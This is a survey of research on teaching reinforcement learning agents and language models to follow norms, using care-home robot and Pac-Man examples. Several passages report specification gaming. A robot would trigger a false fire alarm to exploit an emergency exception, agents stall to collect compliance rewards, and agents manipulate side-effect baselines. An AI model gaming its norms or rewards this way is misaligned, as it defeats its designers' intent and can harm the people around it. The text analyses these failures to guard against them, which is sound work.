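An outside filter cannot teach an agent to plan around the norms. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road. The filter stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock, a situation in which every action violates a norm, and the filter detects it only once the car is in it.

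An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), moves the theorem prover into training. A second reward function returns −1 when the agent takes an action that the prover shows to be forbidden, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function for the task and another for the norms. In each state it keeps the actions with the highest norm value, then picks the best of these for the task. Because the norm value always comes first, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, so the designer doesn't have to weigh it against the task reward. An agent can also combine the two Q-functions in a weighted sum, and both versions learned the same policy in the first test below.

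That test used a tiny maze with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter cut the score of the agent trained without norms to almost zero, probably because that agent's plans depended on eating the ghost. It did not lower the norm-guided agent's score. Without the filter, the norm-guided agent still ate a ghost about once in seven games, so training alone was not a substitute for the filter.

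Norm-guided learning also fails on contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. Suppose the care-home robot has to go through the bedroom because the other corridor is closed. It gets −1 whether it enters silently or noisily, so it chooses whichever is faster. Neufeld showed this failure in a game about a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The norms forbid the merchant to enter dangerous areas, and require it to give up its goods if bandits attack it there. When the norm-guided merchant had to pass through a dangerous area, it fought the bandits and kept its goods.

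Neufeld's remedy, violation counting, records how many norms each action breaks. The agent first keeps the actions with the best long-run norm value, narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and then picks the one that is best for the task. Entering silently breaks one rule and entering noisily breaks two, so the robot enters silently. The merchant also gave up its goods under this method.

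The agent compares actions by long-run value first so that it doesn't avoid one violation now by committing several later. However, this value counts the steps on which the agent breaks any norm, not the number of norms broken. For example, a robot might have a rule against being in the bedroom at night, which it breaks on every step it spends there. If it can rush through in one noisy step or creep through in two silent ones, it will rush, because that means one step in violation instead of two. The count of violations doesn't affect this choice because it is only used to break ties in long-run value.

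Neufeld also changed the definition of a violation. The original supervisor could detect a violation only if the prover showed that the chosen action itself was forbidden. This doesn't work for duties an agent can fulfil in more than one way. For example, the robot might be silent by standing still or switching to a quiet motor, and neither action is obligatory by itself. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the prover can show that something is obligatory but cannot show that it is the case.

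Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow and repeats much of the work, because the prover's output depends only on the action and the labels that describe the state. Neufeld therefore runs it in advance for the combinations of labels and actions, and stores the number of violations for each. During training, the agent looks up the number in this "normative filter". The number of possible combinations doubles with each added label, from about a thousand for ten labels to about a million for twenty, although many may never occur.

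### Restraining bolts

Restraining bolts avoid theorem proving. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and named them after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A designer writes a formula in temporal logic and sets a reward that the agent receives when the formula comes true.

Such a formula can depend on the past, but the reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the home's rules require a robot that enters at night to stay silent until it leaves. At 7:05 in the morning, a robot that came in at 6:55 still has to be silent, but one that came in at 7:01 does not. Both are in the same room at the same time, so their ordinary states are identical.

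A program solves this by translating the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each step and moves between a fixed number of states. Here it needs three:

- In the *free* state, the robot has no duty of silence.
- In the *bound* state, it has entered at night and has been silent so far. It returns to the free state when it leaves.
- The *violation* state follows when a bound robot makes a noise, and triggers the reward or penalty.

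The learner's new state combines its ordinary state with the automaton's. The robot can therefore use ordinary Q-learning to learn one value for moving noisily at 7:05 when it is free and another when it is bound.

#### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

The original restraining bolts reward an agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, explain why this goes wrong with conditional norms. A robot complies with "do not enter the room at night" on every step it spends elsewhere, so it can keep collecting rewards by never finishing its delivery.

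In one example, a merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt gives *r* points for each step that complies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant will leave the tree alone only if *r* exceeds 103. But the merchant can also stay in a dangerous area for 15 steps, collecting *r* points on each, until its injuries end the game, whereas delivering the ore takes only 10 steps. It will prefer to deliver only if *r* is below 60, so no value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

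Normative restraining bolts therefore use formulas that describe violations, with a penalty attached to each. They follow the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily brings a sanction. An agent gains nothing from a norm that doesn't currently apply, so it has no incentive to stall. In the formulas below, ♢ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

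| Rule | Formula | Reward when it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter at night | ♢(night ∧ enter) | −*r*₁ |
| If you enter at night, be silent | ♢(night ∧ enter ∧ ¬silent) | −*r*₂ |
| In an emergency, you may enter | ♢(night ∧ enter ∧ emergency) | +*r*₁ |

Suppose the robot's usual 6-step route now goes through the bedroom, while the 9-step route still avoids it. Moving silently takes one extra step, and the penalties *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 5 and 4. Without discounting, the long route is worth −9, the silent shortcut −7 − 5 = −12, and the noisy shortcut −6 − 5 − 4 = −15, so the robot takes the long route. If that route is closed, the robot goes through the bedroom silently, as the contrary-to-duty rule requires. In an emergency, the third formula cancels the first penalty, which raises the value of the silent shortcut to −7. The robot then takes the shortcut even though it is only delivering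 linen, because the rule permits entry in an emergency for any purpose.

To keep silence compulsory until the robot leaves, the second formula becomes ♢(night ∧ enter ∧ (¬leave U ¬silent)), where U means "until". The automaton must also detect repeated violations, so Neufeld and colleagues reset it after each one. For a continuing duty such as this, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation. If a robot is noisy as it enters, the automaton goes directly from the free state to the violation state, and the reset returns it to the free state. That robot is penalised once and can then make noise without further penalty, while a robot that enters silently and later bumps into a chair is penalised for every noisy step. The designers could largely avoid this by tying the duty to being in the room at night instead of to the moment of entry.

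Neufeld and colleagues found by trial and error that penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to give up the goods produced the right behaviour in the merchant game. The merchant unloaded its goods when it was forced through the first area, and it avoided the second area even though there were more resources that way. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area after the first violation.

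### Putting norms in order

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the same three researchers, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, replaced the trial and error with an algorithm. They treat each norm as a separate objective with its own Q-function. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm finds the penalties using the convex-hull method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had applied to moral rewards. Neufeld and colleagues call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt.

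The first guarantee covers norms that never force a choice between them. A policy is "maximally compliant" if no other policy does better on any of the norms from any state. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, because each violation scores −1 and the highest total therefore corresponds to the smallest discounted count. They also show that such a policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. The bedroom rules meet this condition when the robot can always go round, but it might no longer hold with a rule about collecting the supper tray by midnight.

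When norms conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. The algorithm keeps the policies with the fewest violations of the top norm, then those among them with the fewest violations of the second, and so on. At least one policy always remains, and any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is among those that remain.

The guarantees allow for unavoidable violations, unlike Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of an ethical policy. But later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts as about 0.35 of an immediate one, so a robot would enter the bedroom twice in ten steps' time to avoid entering it once now.

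Neufeld and colleagues tested ordered bolts in three versions of the merchant game:

| Case | Norms | Computed penalties | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | First, reach the market by sunset; second, avoid dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crosses the one dangerous area it cannot avoid and skips the other |
| Contrary-to-duty | Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Gives up its goods in the first area and avoids the second |
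| Norm change | Take no wood; from step 15, may take wood if carrying none | 88.1, cancelled by the permission | Passes the first tree, takes wood from the second, then stops |

When the two norms conflict, the danger norm has the larger penalty even though it is less important. A penalty only has to be large enough to produce behavior that the rest of the reward doesn't. The merchant already earns points by reaching the market, so the sunset norm probably needed only a small penalty, but the richer route led through danger. With the danger norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out.

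The third case shows that an agent can switch norms on and off without retraining, by setting a norm's weight to zero or restoring it. But the stored Q-values are calculated as if the agent goes back to its old policy after the next action, so the new policy may be worse than the best one under the new norms.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of time and memory. Even in a small grid world, the computation for the two norms in the conflict case took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Each additional norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, and the computation time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

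#### Larger environments and looser priorities

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives up exact penalties in order to use neural networks. It also gives up a strict ranking of norms, because under such a ranking a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would stay forever in the garage, where collisions are impossible. The linen robot with the enormous penalty stood still for the same reason.

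Instead, they search for penalties by training agents with many different penalty values and scoring the results. An agent's score is its average game score, as a fraction of the maximum, plus the share of possible violations it avoided for each norm. Each step up in rank multiplies a norm's share by a number *b*. A large *b* makes the ranking nearly strict, while a small one can favor an agent that violates a high-ranked norm slightly more often but a low-ranked one far less. For one set of norms, raising *b* improved compliance with the top norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

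Neufeld and colleagues returned to Pac-Man, training 20 agents per setting and playing 10,000 games with each. Under the vegan norm, agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with about 3.7 without it. A harder test added a conflicting norm of higher rank, which required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, so the best compromise was to eat exactly one. Agents trained with an algorithm called PPO ate 1.03 on average and broke the higher norm in under 4% of games. Those trained with deep Q-networks, the neural version of Q-learning, broke it in 41% of games and won only 18%. Penalties alone are therefore not enough, because the result also depends on how well the learning algorithm handles conflicting norms.

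### Exceptions nobody wrote down

The bedroom rules make an exception for emergencies, but nobody can list every good reason to break a norm. Tulcan (2026), in *Built to Behave*, proposes a bolt that treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation whenever those values justify it. If the bedroom rule is meant to protect the resident's wellbeing, a robot with this bolt could go in to turn off a heater that was making her ill, even if the rules didn't define that as an emergency. The designers would then have to specify the values as well as the norms.

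The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses arguments to decide whether a norm applies. The learner is Pinocchio, who pursues rewards without regard to right and wrong, and a supervising program plays his adviser, Jiminy Cricket. The supervisor contains a model of each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, and each model supplies arguments. In the bedroom example, "the fire alarm is ringing" attacks the prohibition, and "this is a drill" attacks the argument from the alarm. The supervisor accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, discards the ones they defeat, and repeats the process, so the prohibition stands during a drill. It reports violations to the learner, which keeps a separate Q-function for violations.

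This pipeline automates two steps. The supervisor determines which norms apply in each situation, and an algorithm called ARIA extracts the exceptions to a norm, and the exceptions to those exceptions, from records of behaviour. ARIA must be given the norm beforehand. Alcaraz reviews existing methods of finding norms in data and leaves the choice of method to the user.

The thesis also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms instead of following them. Exceptions make this easy. In the example with the linen, the robot loses 9 points by going round and 7 by taking a silent shortcut in an emergency. If it can set off the fire alarm in one step, it loses only 8 points in total by creating the emergency and taking the shortcut, so it will set off the alarm, and none of the three formulas will record a violation. Alcaraz proposes definitions of norm avoidance and ways for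 a reinforcement learner to limit it. The designers could also write a rule against false alarms, but then they would have to think of every such trick in advance.

### What the formulas depend on

All these methods rely on labels, which connect the words in a norm to what is happening. A program can check "night" against a clock, but "silent" depends on who is listening, and even people disagree about what counts as an emergency. Labels caused trouble even in Pac-Man, where the game supplies them perfectly. The first supervisor missed the ghost that became scared in the same step that Pac-Man ate it, because the label arrived too late. In the 2026 experiments, agents that learned from images broke the vegetarian norm about twice as often as those that received a list of features, since scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a program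 that learned the labels from images would make mistakes, so the agent would sometimes be penalised wrongly or escape a penalty it deserved.

The methods also need a norm that someone has written down or can at least state. A care home may have a written rule about entering bedrooms at night but none about how close a robot may come to someone who is crying.

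## Learning unwritten norms from demonstrations and sanctions

A new care worker soon learns the unwritten norm for how close to stand to a crying resident. She watches her colleagues, and if she gets it wrong, somebody frowns or takes her aside. Researchers have tried to teach machines from the same two sources. Demonstrations show how people behave, and sanctions are responses, such as disapproval or exclusion, that penalise a violation.

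### Learning a norm from examples

Wu and Lin's ethics shaping turns records of behaviour straight into extra rewards. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, keep what the agent learns from examples separate from what it learns from its task. They used the vegan version of Pac-Man, but the agent never received the norm as a rule. It had to learn it as follows:

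1. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm studies 100 recorded games in which the player avoids eating ghosts, and estimates a reward function that would explain this play.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated reward produces a constraint policy. Separate training on the game's own score produces a reward-maximising policy.
3. A third program, the orchestrator, chooses which of the two policies makes each move. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option pays best in which situation. Here it looks only at how far Pac-Man is from the nearest scared ghost.

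The orchestrator's reward for its choice is

λ(*r*_C + γ*V*_C(*s*′)) + (1 − λ)(*r*_R + γ*V*_R(*s*′))

The terms marked C come from the estimated constraint reward, and those marked R come from the game score. Each pair adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, so the orchestrator's choice also reflects later consequences. The designer sets λ between 0, where only the score counts, and 1, where only the norm counts.

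The reward-maximising policy scored 1,676 points per game on average. The constraint policy scored 1,269, close to the 1,370 possible without eating ghosts, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. With a moderate λ, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, use the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then switch back. Noothigattu and colleagues combined two finished policies instead of adding the two rewards so that an observer can see which policy is in use at every step.

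Noothigattu and colleagues used a program, not people, to produce the demonstrations. They trained it with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. Because the program's true reward is known, the estimated reward can be compared with it. Eating a ghost was 1.6 times as bad as losing the game in the true reward (a net loss of 800 points against 500), but about four times as bad in the estimate. The algorithm found the norm but overestimated its importance, because many different reward functions lead to much the same play.

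The designer therefore still has to set the weight λ. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. The designer cannot learn where that threshold lies from the demonstrations.

Demonstrations also take a lot of effort to collect. This experiment used 100 of them to teach one norm in one maze, even though the designers had given the algorithm a list of four features to consider, including the number of ghosts eaten. With that list, it could not have learned a norm about staying out of corners. In a longer version of the work, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), the same team hoped that later algorithms would need only one or two demonstrations. They also expected real people to follow the same norm in different ways. A care-home robot that moved to another home would need new demonstrations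 from the staff there, who may not agree with one another.

### Telling a norm from a habit

Suppose all the staff walk round the left side of the piano in the common room. A robot that only watches them cannot tell whether the home has a norm about this or the chairs simply leave more space on the left.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast define a norm as a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable that the members of the community enforce themselves. By this definition, walking round the left of the piano is a norm only if somebody objects when you go round the right. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medieval Iceland. An official called the law speaker could label an act unlawful, but there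 were no public enforcers, so ordinary citizens had to shun the outlaw and could take his property.

Joel Leibo and colleagues give sanctions a similar role in their theory of appropriateness. They think people mostly act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like theirs, and weigh rewards much less often than economists assume. In their view, sanctions maintain these expectations about behavior and mark some of them as norms.

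Neither account requires a norm to do any good. A community can enforce almost any rule, and many enforce rules about hair, hand gestures or which animals to eat. Researchers call a rule with no direct effect on welfare a "silly rule". Silly rules matter here because a machine cannot derive them from a concern for welfare. A robot that worked out every possible harm in the common room would still not know that the home serves tea clockwise. Silly rules may also be useful to newcomers. Köster and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in which silly rules helped individuals judge whether a group enforced its rules.

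A learner can learn more from watching people if it considers what they would have done without a norm. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who ran the apple-field simulations, built agents that assume most others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own goals. The agents use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate norm as they see others follow or break it.

Seeing people avoid something is stronger evidence of a norm when avoiding it is inconvenient. For example, suppose a robot assigns a 5% probability to a home having a norm against walking on the common-room rug. If the norm exists, 95% of people walk around the rug. If there is no norm and both routes are equally short, half of them walk around it anyway, so each person who does so multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five such people, the probability is 57%. If the rug is instead the quicker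 route and only 10% of people would avoid it without a norm, each detour multiplies the odds by 9.5, and two detours raise the probability to 83%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups of agents that start with different beliefs can also converge on shared norms, because each agent learns from the others' compliance. The method depends on the candidate norms including the right one and on the learner having a fair idea of what people want. For example, if people walk around a rug because it is slippery, a robot that doesn't know this would mistake their detours for a norm.

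### How sanctions teach

Köster and colleagues studied learners that could not easily discover why a norm was useful. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of various colours, earning 4 points for each. The pink berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, each further berry earned it only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it could not easily tell which one had caused the drop. Agents without any rules never learned to avoid the pink berry.

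In a second condition, the pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, but not in its own. Agents could also fire a punishing beam that took 35 points from its target. The agent firing it gained 15 points if the target was marked by the colour change and lost 20 if it was not. Eating a pink berry could now lead to a penalty within a few steps. Counting only the 4 points for the berry and the 35 for the punishment, eating it loses points on average once the others punish more than about 11% of offences. These agents did learn to avoid the poison, and by the end of training they earned more as a group than those without rules, even after deducting the points lost through punishment.

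A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry. Groups with this silly rule earned the most for part of the training, even though they lost a source of food and every successful punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage over the single taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the advantage in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

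The researchers attribute this to practice. Punishing takes the same skills whatever the offence, because the agent has to notice the mark, chase the offender and aim, whereas agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. Two taboos produce more offenders early on, so agents become good at punishing sooner, and reliable punishment then teaches everybody to avoid the poison. Among the 15 populations with the single taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. The researchers also tested each agent outside the game, in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry.

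In this experiment, the researchers chose the taboos, and the environment marked the offenders and rewarded the agents for punishing them. The results therefore concern how a group learns to uphold norms it already has.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn for themselves what their group disapproves of. Agents can sanction each other by zapping. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a public record stores which agent had the opportunity, what it could see, and whether it zapped. Not zapping counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing, and has a built-in motive to punish in line with the prediction.

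Many earlier methods for getting learners to cooperate require them to see one another's rewards. Although people cannot make their rewards visible to others, they can show disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn a city's driving customs from a shared database of occasions when drivers honked.

In their simulations, when a few agents happened to punish something early on, the others learned to predict that punishment and joined in. The researchers tested this in two games in which every agent is tempted to leave the work to others. Groups with the classifier had fewer free riders and earned more per agent, partly because the agents settled on the same way of cooperating. But a group could also settle on a norm that left it worse off than another norm would have.

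### Testing language models on norms they have never met

The foraging agents needed hundreds of millions of training steps, but a new care worker has only a few shifts to learn a workplace's norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a norm at closer to human speed. The paper defines normative competence as the ability to work out a community's norms from behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them. One of its examples is a robot in a care home that has to discover how residents line up for snacks.

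In NormGym, a newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with a task in two parts, for example to take a seat and then leave. Between five and nine scripted agents are there as well, wearing orange, green or blue shirts. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms, all deliberately arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training data:

- 12 concern access, such as leaving only by the left door.
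- 11 concern procedure, such as never moving on two consecutive turns.
- 16 concern coordination, such as queuing at the counter in a zigzag.
- 11 concern allocation, such as a separate exit for each shirt colour.

An agent can always make a move that breaks the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation, which cancels the reward for both parts of the task. It has 200 steps to learn the norm while updating a written guess about it. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. The newcomer then uses its final guess in three new episodes in the café and three in a different place, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route in these tests always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes the whole task without a violation.

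| Newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place | Task completion, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Deep Q-learners, two network designs | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both | 10.7% and 16.0% |
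| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, and the human figure in the table uses only the best of the roughly four attempts at each norm. The figure shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but the average person may have done much worse.

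The deep Q-learners trained for a million steps on each norm separately, with the penalty for violations in their reward, and still did badly. One of them completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only about a tenth of the tasks with the penalties. A likely reason is that a learner loses 10 points for waiting through a whole test episode and 20 for a single violation, so it does better by standing still until it finds a permitted route.

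#### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep a certain distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents moved within that distance 173 times without a sanction, but the model dropped this guess only when it received a sanction itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

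The design of the test may explain part of this gap. When the model is sanctioned, the prompt includes a written notice, and the model's memory of the last ten steps also records it. A sanction against another agent appears as a cross in the picture, which is easier to miss. Evidence from compliance also builds up slowly, so ten steps contain little of it. A model with a fuller written record might do better.

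If the pattern holds outside the game, it matters for the people around the agent, because a robot that learns only from its own violations has to wake a resident before it can learn not to. A care worker can learn this by seeing a colleague make the mistake.

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version practised both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves, and its joint success rose from 0 to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes (three per norm). Its guesses still barely changed after it watched others, so the training had improved its behaviour without teaching it to learn from observation. Larger models might respond better to the same training.

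### Copying everything

A newcomer that learns from others also has to work out which parts of their behaviour matter. In NormGym, even good guesses about the norm included extra rules. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% of the rules had no basis in the norm or the task.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a debate. A small language model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two other models to answer difficult exam questions. The other two share a norm about how to write, such as including a lightning symbol or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise they reply only "No response." Like many human sanctions, this reply signals a mistake without identifying it. The newcomer mostly watches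 at first and takes part more and more over the course of 50 questions.

Showing the newcomer a record of past debates was not enough for it to learn the norms, even when a frontier model took its place. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They built four kinds:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the draft to resemble the other agents' messages.
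- *Infer + Edit* first puts the norm into words and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that the group accepted with ones it refused.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps an estimate of what each of the others believes the norm to be.

All four modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit, the simplest, did best overall, with about 61% of messages following the norm. Infer + Edit reached 63% with the model Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. The modules were good at inserting a symbol but poor at using a word an exact number of times.

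The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that had nothing to do with the norm. The modules copied these too, and modules that followed the norm better tended to copy more habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module found it, but also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Direct Edit and Infer + Edit had little way to avoid copying habits, because they learned only from acceptable messages, where norms and habits look alike. The Contrastive module also learned from refusals, and it copied somewhat less. But if the accepted messages contain both a lightning symbol and a star, and the refused ones contain neither, the comparison cannot show which symbol matters. The newcomer could find out by sending a message with the lightning symbol and no star, or by noticing when a group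 member leaves out the star and the others still answer. Wynn and colleagues call for designs that test this sort of causal question.

Another experiment limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents new habits that used up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet or listing twelve numbered steps. Psychologists have found that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The modules did not become more selective, and both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both dropped by more than half.

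NormGym gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. However, it is much stronger than the models in the debate, and the researchers chose norms it had already mastered. The sanctions were also clearer, because a red cross appears straight after the offending move, while a refusal in the debate applies to a whole message. A frown in a care home is probably clearer than the refusal but less clear than the red cross.

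### When the community is wrong

All of this work takes the community's reactions as the standard, and communities sometimes punish people for things that are not wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that norms can entrench inefficient economies and discriminate unfairly against classes of people. In NormGym, seven of the 50 norms sort agents by shirt colour, and either give each group its own exit or seats or forbid different groups to share an area. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary on purpose, and these seven do no harm in a simulated café, but the skill needed to follow them would also let a robot conform to the rules of a segregated café.

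Norms also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) discusses the work of Nahian and colleagues, who trained a model of normal behaviour on material such as children's stories and used it to guide a reinforcement learner. Stories from even ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned, and a robot trained on them could help perpetuate those ideas.

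Supporters of learning from sanctions have a good reply to the second problem. Wynn and colleagues argue that the usual alignment methods fix a target in advance by training a model on a set of human preferences. An agent that watches what people object to now can change when they do. Köster and colleagues offer evidence for a broader defence. Their agents went on eating poison without any enforcement, and their results suggest that a group able to enforce silly rules can also enforce important ones.

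The first reply helps only after the community has changed its mind. Norms often change because some people break them and others decline to punish the offenders. An agent with a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes works against such change, and enough of these agents could sustain a norm after most people had stopped believing in it. The broader defence applies to unjust norms as much as to good ones, since agents use the same skills to enforce both. The two replies do support the claim that an agent living among people needs to know their norms, but whether it should follow or help enforce a particular norm is a separate decision. Noothigattu and colleagues' design leaves room for that decision because it keeps the policy learned from the community separate and lets a designer reduce its influence.

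Learning from sanctions also gives most weight to the people who are in a position to object. In Vinitsky and colleagues' records, an agent that could have punished but did not counts as approving. Under that rule, if a frightened resident watched a care-home robot go through her belongings and said nothing, the robot would record her silence as approval. Staff do most of the correcting in a care home, so the robot would mainly learn their norms. A resident with advanced dementia might never sanction anyone, so the robot would need another way to take account of how its actions affect her.

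## Rewarding an agent for what others can still achieve

A robot can make life harder for a resident with dementia who never objects, for example by leaving a linen trolley in front of the garden door. Designers can address this by rewarding the robot for what she can still do after it finishes its work. Researchers arrived at this idea while working on negative side effects, and their first remedies did not consider other people's abilities.

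### Penalising side effects without listing them

Instead of penalising side effects one at a time, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a single penalty to cover them all. They start from two examples. A robot crossing a room can go round a vase instead of breaking it, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward:

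*r*(*s*, *a*) − *β* × *d*(*s*′, *b*)

Here *s*′ is the state the agent reaches, *b* is a baseline state, and *d* measures how far the two differ. With a suitable weight *β*, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

Each obvious choice of baseline gives the agent a new way to misbehave:

| Baseline state | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
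| The state at the start | Takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it, because eating it would change the world |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts it back to break, as it would have done anyway |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Puts a vase on the belt without a penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later |

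A program can reduce the last problem by simulating what would happen afterwards, both with and without the action.

The measure *d* can go wrong too. If it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, the first irreversible action incurs the full penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the agent's losses over all *N* states of the environment:

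*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*′; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of state *x* from state *s*. It equals 1 if the agent is already in *x* and gets smaller as the quickest route to *x* gets longer. Breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, protect the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a Q-function *Q*ᵢ for each. Its reward becomes

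*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. Surprisingly, the auxiliary functions can be random, and as few as five were enough in the researchers' small grid worlds. An action that does lasting damage tends to affect many goals at once, so a random sample of goals will usually register it.

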